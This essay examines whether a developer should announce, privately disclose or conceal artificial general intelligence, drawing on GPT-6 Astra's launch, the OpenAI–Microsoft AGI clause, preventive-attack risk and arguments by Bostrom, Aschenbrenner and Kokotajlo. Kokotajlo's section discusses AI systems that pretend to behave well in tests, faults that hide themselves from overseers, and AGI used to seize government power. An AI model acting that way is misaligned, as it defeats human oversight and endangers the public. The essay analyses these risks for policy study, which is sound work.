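# Announcing artificial general intelligence: the risks of destabilising rivals and markets, and how leaks change the decision

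## What an announcement of AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, but there is no agreed test for whether one has succeeded. A company or government that believed it had built AGI would have to decide whether to tell everyone, a few governments, or nobody outside the project. That decision would depend largely on how others might react. A rival state might conclude that it was about to fall permanently behind and use force while it still could, and investors might all rush to buy or sell at once. The news might also leak, and the developer would then face the same reactions at a time it had not chosen.

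The closest thing to such an announcement so far came in late summer 2026, in TIME magazine's interviews with OpenAI's leaders (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, the head of research, said the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the interview, the 80% is an internal estimate, not a measurement on a recognised scale. At about the same time, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

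Days later, on 3 September, OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the arrival of AGI at the press briefing that "it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him more bluntly: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI and posted on X that "AGI has arrived", according to Daily Pakistan.

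It is hard to say whether OpenAI thereby announced AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman, the company's president, claimed AGI but told reporters he would "leave it up to the reader" to decide. The company itself made no formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that when a reporter asked Brockman directly whether this was a declaration, he sidestepped the question and said that AGI was not a sharply bounded line that anyone could measure mathematically.

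### A word without a threshold

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step, but no numerical threshold for either. Anyone applying it would have to choose which jobs to count, whether to weight them by hours or by wages, whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, and how much human checking it may need. Reasonable people could make those choices differently and date AGI years apart. Journalists also word the definition differently. Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI's old definition as covering *all* economically valuable work, while The Next Web gives it as systems generally smarter than humans, without mentioning work.

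Others judge AGI by different standards. The investor Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2026 that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier, with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 all reaching it together. According to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, his reason was that 99% of the time these models gave him a better answer than almost any expert he could ask. That standard tests only how well a model answers questions, so a model could meet it and still fail the Charter's, which requires finished work with little supervision.

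The evidence that Astra meets the Charter's definition of AGI is mixed. Business Standard lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. None of these scores compares Astra with a human worker, so they don't show whether it outperforms people at most jobs. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which uses real occupational tasks, is closer to the Charter's wording, but Blick found no single GDPval figure in the launch that would settle the question.

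The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, has a different idea of general intelligence, based on how well a system copes with something it has never seen. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules, then the goal, then how to reach it. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra has scored both 62.7% and 99.9%.

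Both figures are for the same model, and they differ because of what it could remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard procedure removes the model's internal reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face identical conditions. The second set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With that memory, it also needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

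The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing laboratories. The higher score seems better for judging what the system can do in use, since a customer is unlikely to wipe an agent's memory after each step. If somebody had set the threshold for AGI in advance at 90% on this test, one setting in the test software would have determined whether Astra counted as AGI. ARC Prize does not treat either score as proof of AGI, because its environments, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound.

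### The panel that was to check

For some years, one contract gave the term AGI legal force. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the two companies' attempts to define the term. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that they had agreed AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was concrete enough for lawyers to argue over, but it was an odd measure of intelligence, because earning power depends on customers and prices as well as on what a model can do.

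On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive position at AGI, but would keep a licence to models and products through 2032 regardless. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring early and Microsoft stood to lose, which is presumably why they wanted outsiders to check. OpenAI did not name the panel's members or describe their test in the announcement.

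The panel almost certainly no longer exists. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence, now non-exclusive, runs to 2032. The published terms do not mention a panel. Willison read the new terms as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also stated that the panel was gone and that OpenAI had no formal obligation to announce AGI. That is partly an inference from what the terms omit, but Brockman confirmed the main point in September, telling reporters that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached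 to it.

The change removed a financial motive for OpenAI to declare AGI prematurely, but it also removed the only body that had agreed to check such a declaration. If a company announced AGI today, no one would have the standing to confirm or reject the claim.

### Why the announcement might not matter

If AGI has no agreed threshold and nobody to judge whether a system has met it, announcing it may have little effect. An announcement can influence people only to the extent that they learn something new from it, and AI capability has reached the public in steps, each release somewhat stronger than the last. Anyone who follows the field already knows roughly what the best systems can do, so calling one of them "AGI" adds little to what people can learn from the product itself. Brockman's own account is consistent with this. According to Fortune, he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces,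 not in the one big moment he had originally predicted.

Use also lags behind capability. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and even after a wide release, firms would need time to reorganise their work around it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler concludes that nothing will change overnight and doubts that people will be able to identify a single moment when everything changed, even in hindsight. He thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

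Repeated claims have also weakened the term. Huang had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. According to The Verge's report, as reproduced by SoylentNews, he then partly took it back by putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Andreessen made his claim in the same year. In July Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which is a larger claim than AGI. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* explains the singularity as the point where AI overtakes human intelligence and starts improving at a rate that people struggle to predict or control. By the time Astra came out, listeners had heard these claims from people with something to sell and had reason to discount them.

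This argument seems right about the word "AGI". A general or fund manager who changed plans because of the sentence "Welcome to the AGI era" would be reacting to very little information. But the argument depends on outsiders being able to see roughly how capable the most advanced systems are, and they might not be able to.

### News of a hidden lead

The *disclosure gap* is the time between when a developer first has a capability internally and when it makes that capability public. The small-steps argument holds while this gap is short. If the gap grew to a year or more, rivals could learn from a truthful statement of what the developer had that they had badly misjudged their own position, whether or not the statement used the word AGI.

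Some gap always exists, because a developer has to train and test a model before selling it. TIME's reporter watched 16 Astra agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof, and the article appeared eight days before the release. Fried reported that OpenAI had by then slowed the release to add safety testing. The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft included a category for models "intended for internal deployment or research only". None of this points to a long gap. OpenAI was discussing Astra with journalists before anyone could buy it, which suggests it was not trying to hide the model.

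The capability most likely to stretch the gap is AI that does AI research. Suppose that one developer is six months ahead of another and that both work at the same pace. The leader then builds a system that doubles the speed of its own research and tells nobody. A year later it has done two years' worth of work at the old pace, its rival has done one, and the lead has grown from six months to eighteen. If the leader kept releasing products on the old schedule, the rival would still believe that it was six months behind. (The doubling is invented for the example. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could keep the real figure well below two.)

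OpenAI is openly trying to build something of this kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told TIME that automating the work of an AI researcher was one of the company's research goals. On the day Astra launched, according to Latent Space, he described it as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Earlier models also played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, which OpenAI says was a first. Siegler thinks the AGI label is empty, but he writes that this work, if it accelerates, is arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI. People who are sceptical of AGI announcements and people who fear them can therefore agree about September 2026, though they still disagree about whether a developer could get far ahead without the rest of the world noticing.

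*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes one form the dangerous kind of news might take. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its forthcoming model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million computer programmers as good as the best 1% of humans.

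The question specifies a quantity and a level of skill, so a defence ministry can start working out the consequences without a definition of AGI. Mitre inferred that such a model could upset the present balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Because the model is described as "forthcoming", other states would hear of it before anyone had used it, and would have time to act.

Rival states might want to act because of two of the five problems in Mitre's testimony. The first is that AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", for instance a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could win with the first strike. In the extreme case this would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The second is that the race itself might set off a conflict that superiority was supposed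 to deter. A state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage can wait and hope for mercy, or it can make a *preventive attack*, using force or sabotage now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotage, such as wrecking a data centre or corrupting a training run, might fall well short of open war.

A state's decision to launch a preventive attack depends on what it believes about a rival's programme. It might strike a programme that had exaggerated its results, and it would leave alone a far more capable one that it had never heard of. The decision to announce could therefore matter separately from the decision to build. Mitre did not estimate the probability of any of these outcomes, and his million programmers were hypothetical.

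Part of that case has since come closer to happening. In the week of the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says that in testing, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's browser. A foreign intelligence service would have learned more from that disclosure than from anything Brockman said about AGI, so the disclosure deserved far more headlines than it got.

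### Who could speak, and to whom

An *official statement* is a claim made openly by the company or government that runs the programme. Brockman's claim in September partly fits this definition, since he holds high office at OpenAI and spoke at its briefing, but he spoke for himself. Huang and Andreessen run no such programme, so their claims were outside opinion. A government could make an official statement about its own project. It could also speak about a company's project, with or without the company's consent.

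A rival state might reveal a developer's programme before the developer announces it. If its spies found evidence of an advanced programme abroad, the state could publish that evidence to embarrass the developer or to justify a programme of its own. It could also act on the evidence without publishing it, and the developer would go on believing that its secret was safe.

A *leak* is a disclosure that the programme's leaders did not authorise, whether through an insider, an accident or a theft. Some insiders at AI companies are willing to speak in public. Daily Pakistan reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI. As reported, he warned about where the work was heading but did not disclose a secret system, so this was not a leak in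 the sense used here. An insider who shared his concerns and knew of a concealed breakthrough could leak it.

The developer has three broad choices. It can announce publicly. It can use *private notification*, which means telling selected governments before, or instead of, telling the public. Or it can conceal what it has and run a *hidden programme*, an AI project whose existence or level of capability it keeps from the public and from rivals. Even a well-known company would be running a hidden programme if it sold one model and secretly kept a much stronger one for internal use.

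The choices differ in how much room they leave the developer to change course. The developer cannot withdraw a public announcement once rivals have begun to act on it. After notifying officials privately, it can still go public, but each official who knows might leak the news. Concealment keeps both other options open while the secret lasts, but the developer does not fully control how long that is.

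## The case for keeping AGI secret at first

A developer that keeps AGI secret can still announce it later, so a developer unsure how others will react has a reason to start with silence. But no named writer seems to defend full concealment, in which nobody outside the project learns that the system exists. Writers on AI strategy have argued for narrower kinds of secrecy, or have raised the problem without settling it, so the case for full concealment given here is a reconstruction from what they wrote.

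### The danger of being believed

A preventive attack depends on what a state believes about a rival's programme, so the state's ignorance or disbelief could protect the developer. A RAND study found the odds of preventive attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Discussing that study in *Import AI 430*, an October 2025 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that people who work on AI policy are "caught in a trap". They can tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, and so spread the belief that makes an attack more likely, or they can mostly keep quiet and "hope that the powerful machines can create stability upon their arrival".

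Clark did not choose between announcing AGI and keeping it secret, so it would be wrong to cite him as an advocate of secrecy. He expected most people to say that keeping policymakers in the dark is crazy, and he replied only that this was not an "ironclad response". He passed on RAND's suggestion to make attacks more difficult by dispersing and hardening data centres, which requires no secrecy about AGI. In the same issue, in a short review of a book predicting that AI will kill everyone, he urged people to say what they think.

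Clark's dilemma is also about a different belief. He asked whether to persuade leaders that AGI matters, whereas a developer's secrecy would keep them from believing that a rival is close to getting it. A leader would need both beliefs to have a reason to attack. A developer could conceal its own system while officials went on discussing AGI in general, which is easier to defend than keeping a government ignorant of the whole subject.

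A little evidence suggests that such beliefs affect what officials would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first to develop AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. These were exercises, though, and a more aggressive response did not necessarily mean an attack.

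Secrecy will not stop a rival from guessing. If its leaders already think AGI would be decisive, and they can see a competitor building enormous data centres, they may assume that the competitor is far ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress for the risks they had taken. She also thinks that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. A government could make the same mistake about a hidden programme and attack to prevent a lead that did not exist. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, consider whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

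A defender of secrecy can reply that suspicion is a weaker basis for war than a public announcement. A president who only suspects a breakthrough still has to convince his generals that the target is worth the risk. This seems right for open force but less so for sabotage, which takes fewer resources and less certainty. The argument is therefore strongest when the rival doesn't know about the programme and hasn't begun to look for it.

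### Proof that it can be done

A government deciding whether to invest heavily in AGI doesn't know whether anyone can build it or which methods would work. A credible announcement would show that it can be built and strongly suggest how. If a company known for training ever larger language models announced and demonstrated AGI, rivals would infer that this approach was good enough, even without seeing the company's code, and would move money to it from the alternatives.

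The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness would make a race to develop AI closer. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practicable. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in their computing power and data, so more of them get close to finishing at about the same time. The leader then risks losing its lead if it pauses or accepts a safety measure that makes its system, say, a hundred times slower. In Bostrom's example, building and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the system works, and a less careful team may overtake one that spends those months on safety.

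The number of rivals matters too, because even one going ahead without safeguards is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 41% with five rivals and 88% with twenty.

However, an announcement need not reveal any code, and Bostrom is less sure about openness that is limited to capabilities. He calls its effect "mixed". In a footnote, he cites a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which developers who know more about one another's capabilities race harder and are less likely to end up with a system they can control, even if the information does not help them design AI. This is the closest his paper comes to an argument against announcing AGI.

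Bostrom also lists benefits of openness. Outsiders who can examine a system may catch dangers that its builders miss, because it is easier to deceive oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are constantly tested. Knowing what AI can do helps societies plan and decide when to invest more in controlling it. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep AI's benefits for itself. If competitors trust that they would share in those benefits even after losing the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals.

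He argues that if a government can see what a laboratory's systems are capable of, it can tell when to step in and take control. This gives a company a motive for secrecy that has little to do with safety. A company that said it was hiding AGI to avoid a race might really be hiding it to avoid nationalisation.

This second argument is weaker by 2026, because rivals already have reason to think AGI might be possible. The largest AI companies openly say they are building it, and OpenAI's president has said that, for him, it is here. But a rival that had discounted such claims as marketing would still learn from a demonstrated system that present methods are enough to reach AGI, and what it costs. The argument is probably stronger for governments that have held back than for companies already spending all they can raise.

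### Hiding how it works, or that it exists

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued forcefully for strict security at AI laboratories to protect model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained system, and anyone who copies that file has the system without having paid for the research or the training. Algorithmic secrets are the technical discoveries needed to build such a system.

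He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. A laboratory that kept two years of such progress to itself would have an advantage equivalent to ten times as much computing power, and after four years a hundred times as much. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories by perhaps a factor of three.

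Aschenbrenner's worst case is that someone steals a system that can do AI research just before its owner starts using it to speed up its own work. The thief could run copies of it as researchers and catch up even from far behind. Both sides would then be racing, with almost no lead for either. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years leaves reasonable room to make such a system safe, and one or two months leaves none.

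The argument holds only if the secret can be kept, and he is more hopeful about protecting methods than weights. Perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a breakthrough, and trading firms manage to protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. For weights, he cites a security specialist's view that a company acting alone, even in a crash programme, probably could not stop China from stealing them if that were China's top priority. Reducing the chance of theft to below 10% would more or less require a government project, with data centres cut off from outside networks and staff working in secure rooms under constant monitoring.

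Critics object that tighter security would slow American laboratories down. Aschenbrenner answers that a country is better off researching at 90% of full speed and keeping the results than researching at full speed and having them all stolen. His argument holds only if there are still secrets to protect. In 2024 he warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. That period has passed, so if he was right and security has not improved enough, some secrets have already leaked.

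None of these measures requires anyone to hide that AGI exists. Aschenbrenner compares AGI secrets to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, both of which the United States openly says it is building. The trading firms don't hide their existence either. His historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes that this doomed their project, though that is a lot to attribute to one measurement. The Germans already knew about nuclear fission, so if the secrecy helped, it helped by hiding a result from people who knew the general goal.

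Aschenbrenner's argument can be extended to support hiding AGI's existence, though he does not take that step himself. He writes that the "saving grace" of weak security is that China's leaders are probably not yet convinced of AGI's importance, and so have not made the most extreme efforts to steal it. He expects them to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people once they are convinced. An announcement might convince them, in which case hiding the system's existence would also help protect its design. Aschenbrenner was evidently not trying to keep the subject quiet, since he published an essay saying that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever built.

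Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it, as Bostrom observes. If a famous laboratory suddenly moved its researchers into windowless rooms and restricted their freedom to leave the company, foreign intelligence services would wonder why. The best response is to introduce security measures early and gradually, so that nothing visible from outside changes when AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner also favours starting early, because he expects a sudden crackdown later to disrupt research far more.

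### Time before the reaction

A technical lead gives a developer time before its rivals catch up, and silence gives it time before governments, investors and the public respond. The case for silence has to draw on Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's arguments for the value of a lead. Aschenbrenner would use the time for perhaps six more months of research into making the system do what its developers intend, for building defences against any new weapons it makes possible, and for letting human leaders think before they decide. A supporter of concealment could add that all three would go better without customers demanding access or ministers demanding control.

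Computer security offers a precedent. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes after a fix is ready. A developer whose system could find thousands of such flaws would have a similar reason to wait, because attackers would learn from an early announcement that the flaws exist and can be found.

But the precedent depends on telling somebody, because hospitals and electricity companies cannot prepare for a threat they have never heard of. The developer could partly get round this by sending fixes to software makers without explaining how it found the flaws. That might work for software, but it would not work for the defences that take longest to build, which are those that need new factories or public money, such as vaccine stockpiles.

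A developer can also take time to test a system without hiding it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it launched in September 2026, because of safety concerns. The public knows the model exists but cannot use it. A defender of secrecy would answer that a foreign government cares about what OpenAI has, whether or not it is for sale, and may be more alarmed by a model too dangerous to release than by an ordinary product.

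People at Anthropic and OpenAI and among AI researchers have reportedly discussed keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only, or no longer training new ones. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, a Turkish account of an Axios report, describes these discussions and cites unnamed sources who said that both companies have systems far more advanced than those they sell, and that the models were getting harder to control even in the companies' own tests. In NDTV's *काबू से बाहर हो रहा है AI*, another account of the report, Anthropic responds that keeping a model secret does not make it safe.

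Anthropic is right about that. The delay helps only if the developer uses it for testing and defence, and a developer that nobody is watching will be tempted to use it to extend its lead. The best answer is secret supervision by people with the power to stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse describes such an arrangement for a possible US government project. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve each larger training run, and a separate team would work only on estimating the risk. But if the project paused because of an imminent catastrophic risk, she would want the United States to tell China and, ideally, show it verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm.

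## The case for telling the public

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that any group small enough to keep AGI secret is too small to judge whether it is safe. That would include a secret board of experts. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, a higher bar than most people set. He expected the first company to build one to keep it secret for some months by default. Its leaders would then try to keep the secret for longer, fearing a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown, while the system did more and more of their research.

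### A few dozen judges

In a secret project, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similar number of company executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo lists some of the questions they would face. Should the system always obey its owners, or should it alert the public if they turn corrupt? If it behaves well in tests, is it only pretending? Is it worth redesigning the system so that people can monitor its thoughts, if that would take a lot of time and make it weaker? Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they argued and calculated until they were satisfied it would not. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but with less calculation and more speculation.

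He worries most about faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing them. Engineers can find other faults by trial and error. But a single self-concealing fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few such faults.

Kokotajlo judges that secrecy will most likely produce a system with the wrong goals, run by people who think it has the right ones. He offers little support for "most likely", and the percentages in his footnote add up to 95% and include two categories he never defines. But his argument needs only the weaker and much more plausible claim that more reviewers with different employers would catch more mistakes. This claim fits Bostrom's point that people deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about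 its abilities. Kokotajlo reckons that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. A defender of secrecy could reply that a hundred experts with full access might find more mistakes than ten thousand with partial access.

If the small group made the system do exactly what they wanted, they could use it to take over the US government. Kokotajlo thinks that even well-meaning people would face lesser temptations. For example, executives who had taken reckless risks might fear going on trial once they gave up control, and ask the system how to avoid it.

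Telling the president would not necessarily help. If the company had not told the White House, a whistleblower could alarm the president into shutting the project down. If the company had told him and asked for his help in keeping the technology from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. He would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each might leak. On this argument, notifying one's own government could protect a project from scrutiny. Kokotajlo is reasoning from incentives, and his nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding.

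### Public capabilities, private weights

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would set off an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. By 2025 he had come to doubt that good people would resist these temptations. He also thought that the race was happening anyway and that a serious slowdown would need international agreement. He had decided, too, that his earlier view of openness was too simple because it treated openness as a single scale from secrecy to free publication of weights and code.

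Under his compromise, the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the models and look for flaws in the developer's *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that its systems do not endanger people. But the weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not run a copy.

The AI Futures Project essay suggests several commitments, which companies would make voluntarily and governments would back with regulation:

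- Chief executives promise in public not to train AGI in secret, even if that turns out to be possible.
- Once a company's models reach a set score on chosen benchmarks, it publishes its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model that the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and lets employees criticise it online without vetting what they write.

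A benchmark score triggers the publication of results, so nobody has to decide whether a system counts as AGI. The access proposal is the hardest to carry out, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon types much the same requests as someone who wants the weapon.

Kokotajlo also recommended proposals he had written with Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst. In TIME in October 2024, the two asked developers to disclose major new capabilities when they first appear inside the company, and to publish their safety cases and the goals and rules they train their models to follow. They also asked for legal protection for whistleblowers.

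### If the rival does not know

The arguments about judges and power don't depend on any foreign rival, but rivals do affect how much harm openness could do. Kokotajlo thinks the harm would be small because the Chinese government will find out anyway, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the American public uninformed. He again cites the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

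That shows a determined state can get inside a very secret project, but it is only one case, and in the same war German physicists apparently never learned of Fermi's graphite measurement. A spy's report can also arrive late or fail to convince anyone. If Chinese intelligence took six months to confirm that an American company had AGI, secrecy would have provided roughly the time Aschenbrenner wanted for safety research.

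If the rival doesn't know, the case for openness is weaker but still stands, because too few people would still be making the judgments and they would have too much power. But publication would give the rival news that might lead it to attack preventively, a risk Kokotajlo's essay does not discuss. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, predicts that company and government leaders will exaggerate this harm, and judges that the benefits outweigh it. Someone who put the chance of an attack at several percent could accept everything he says about safety and still disagree with that judgment.

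Publishing internal scores might also speed up the race. Kokotajlo replies that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that safety cases and capability results mostly contain things China will already know or cannot use to go faster. The first claim is a judgement, and Aschenbrenner made the opposite one about China in 2024. The second seems right about safety cases but doubtful about scores. A high score, like an announcement, would show competitors that an approach works. American companies presumably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might learn more from publication than Beijing would.

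### What developers publish now

OpenAI did part of what Kokotajlo had asked on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published a measure of how well the company's models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added that this was more than Anthropic had done.

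A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Log-perplexity* is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved long-standing mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the recent model assigned it 47%.

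Outsiders learned a good deal from this. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and the company admits there isn't much of it. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

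Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Free Press Journal, it says that OpenAI will publish its perplexity progress over time, despite the competitive sensitivity. That may mean regular updates or only the figures already released. The newspaper mentions no schedule.

Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model on general capability.

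This exchange is a small test of whether disclosure speeds up a race. Pachocki had accepted that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, and the first competitor to respond visibly did so by publishing too. But two weeks is too short to show whether anyone also trained faster. The companies also can't easily compare their numbers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token without making its models better.

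Perplexity also misses half of how developers make a model. It measures the model after its first stage of training, on text, and before *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks for reward. Kaplan compared the OpenAI figures with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives the results:

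| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while perplexity barely changed. A developer that had reported only perplexity in those years would have told the public almost nothing about its biggest advance.

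Anthropic's other published measure is better suited to detecting a hidden lead, because AI-led research is the most likely way for a developer to pull ahead without others noticing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based this figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and says Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. It also reported using about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work in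 a sample week in July, and it plans to publish these measures regularly.

OpenAI has released comparable facts less systematically. It said that in mid-August its experiments per researcher reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Which company is more open depends on the subject. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam complains that Anthropic gives less detail than OpenAI or Google about how AI performs on real work inside the company.

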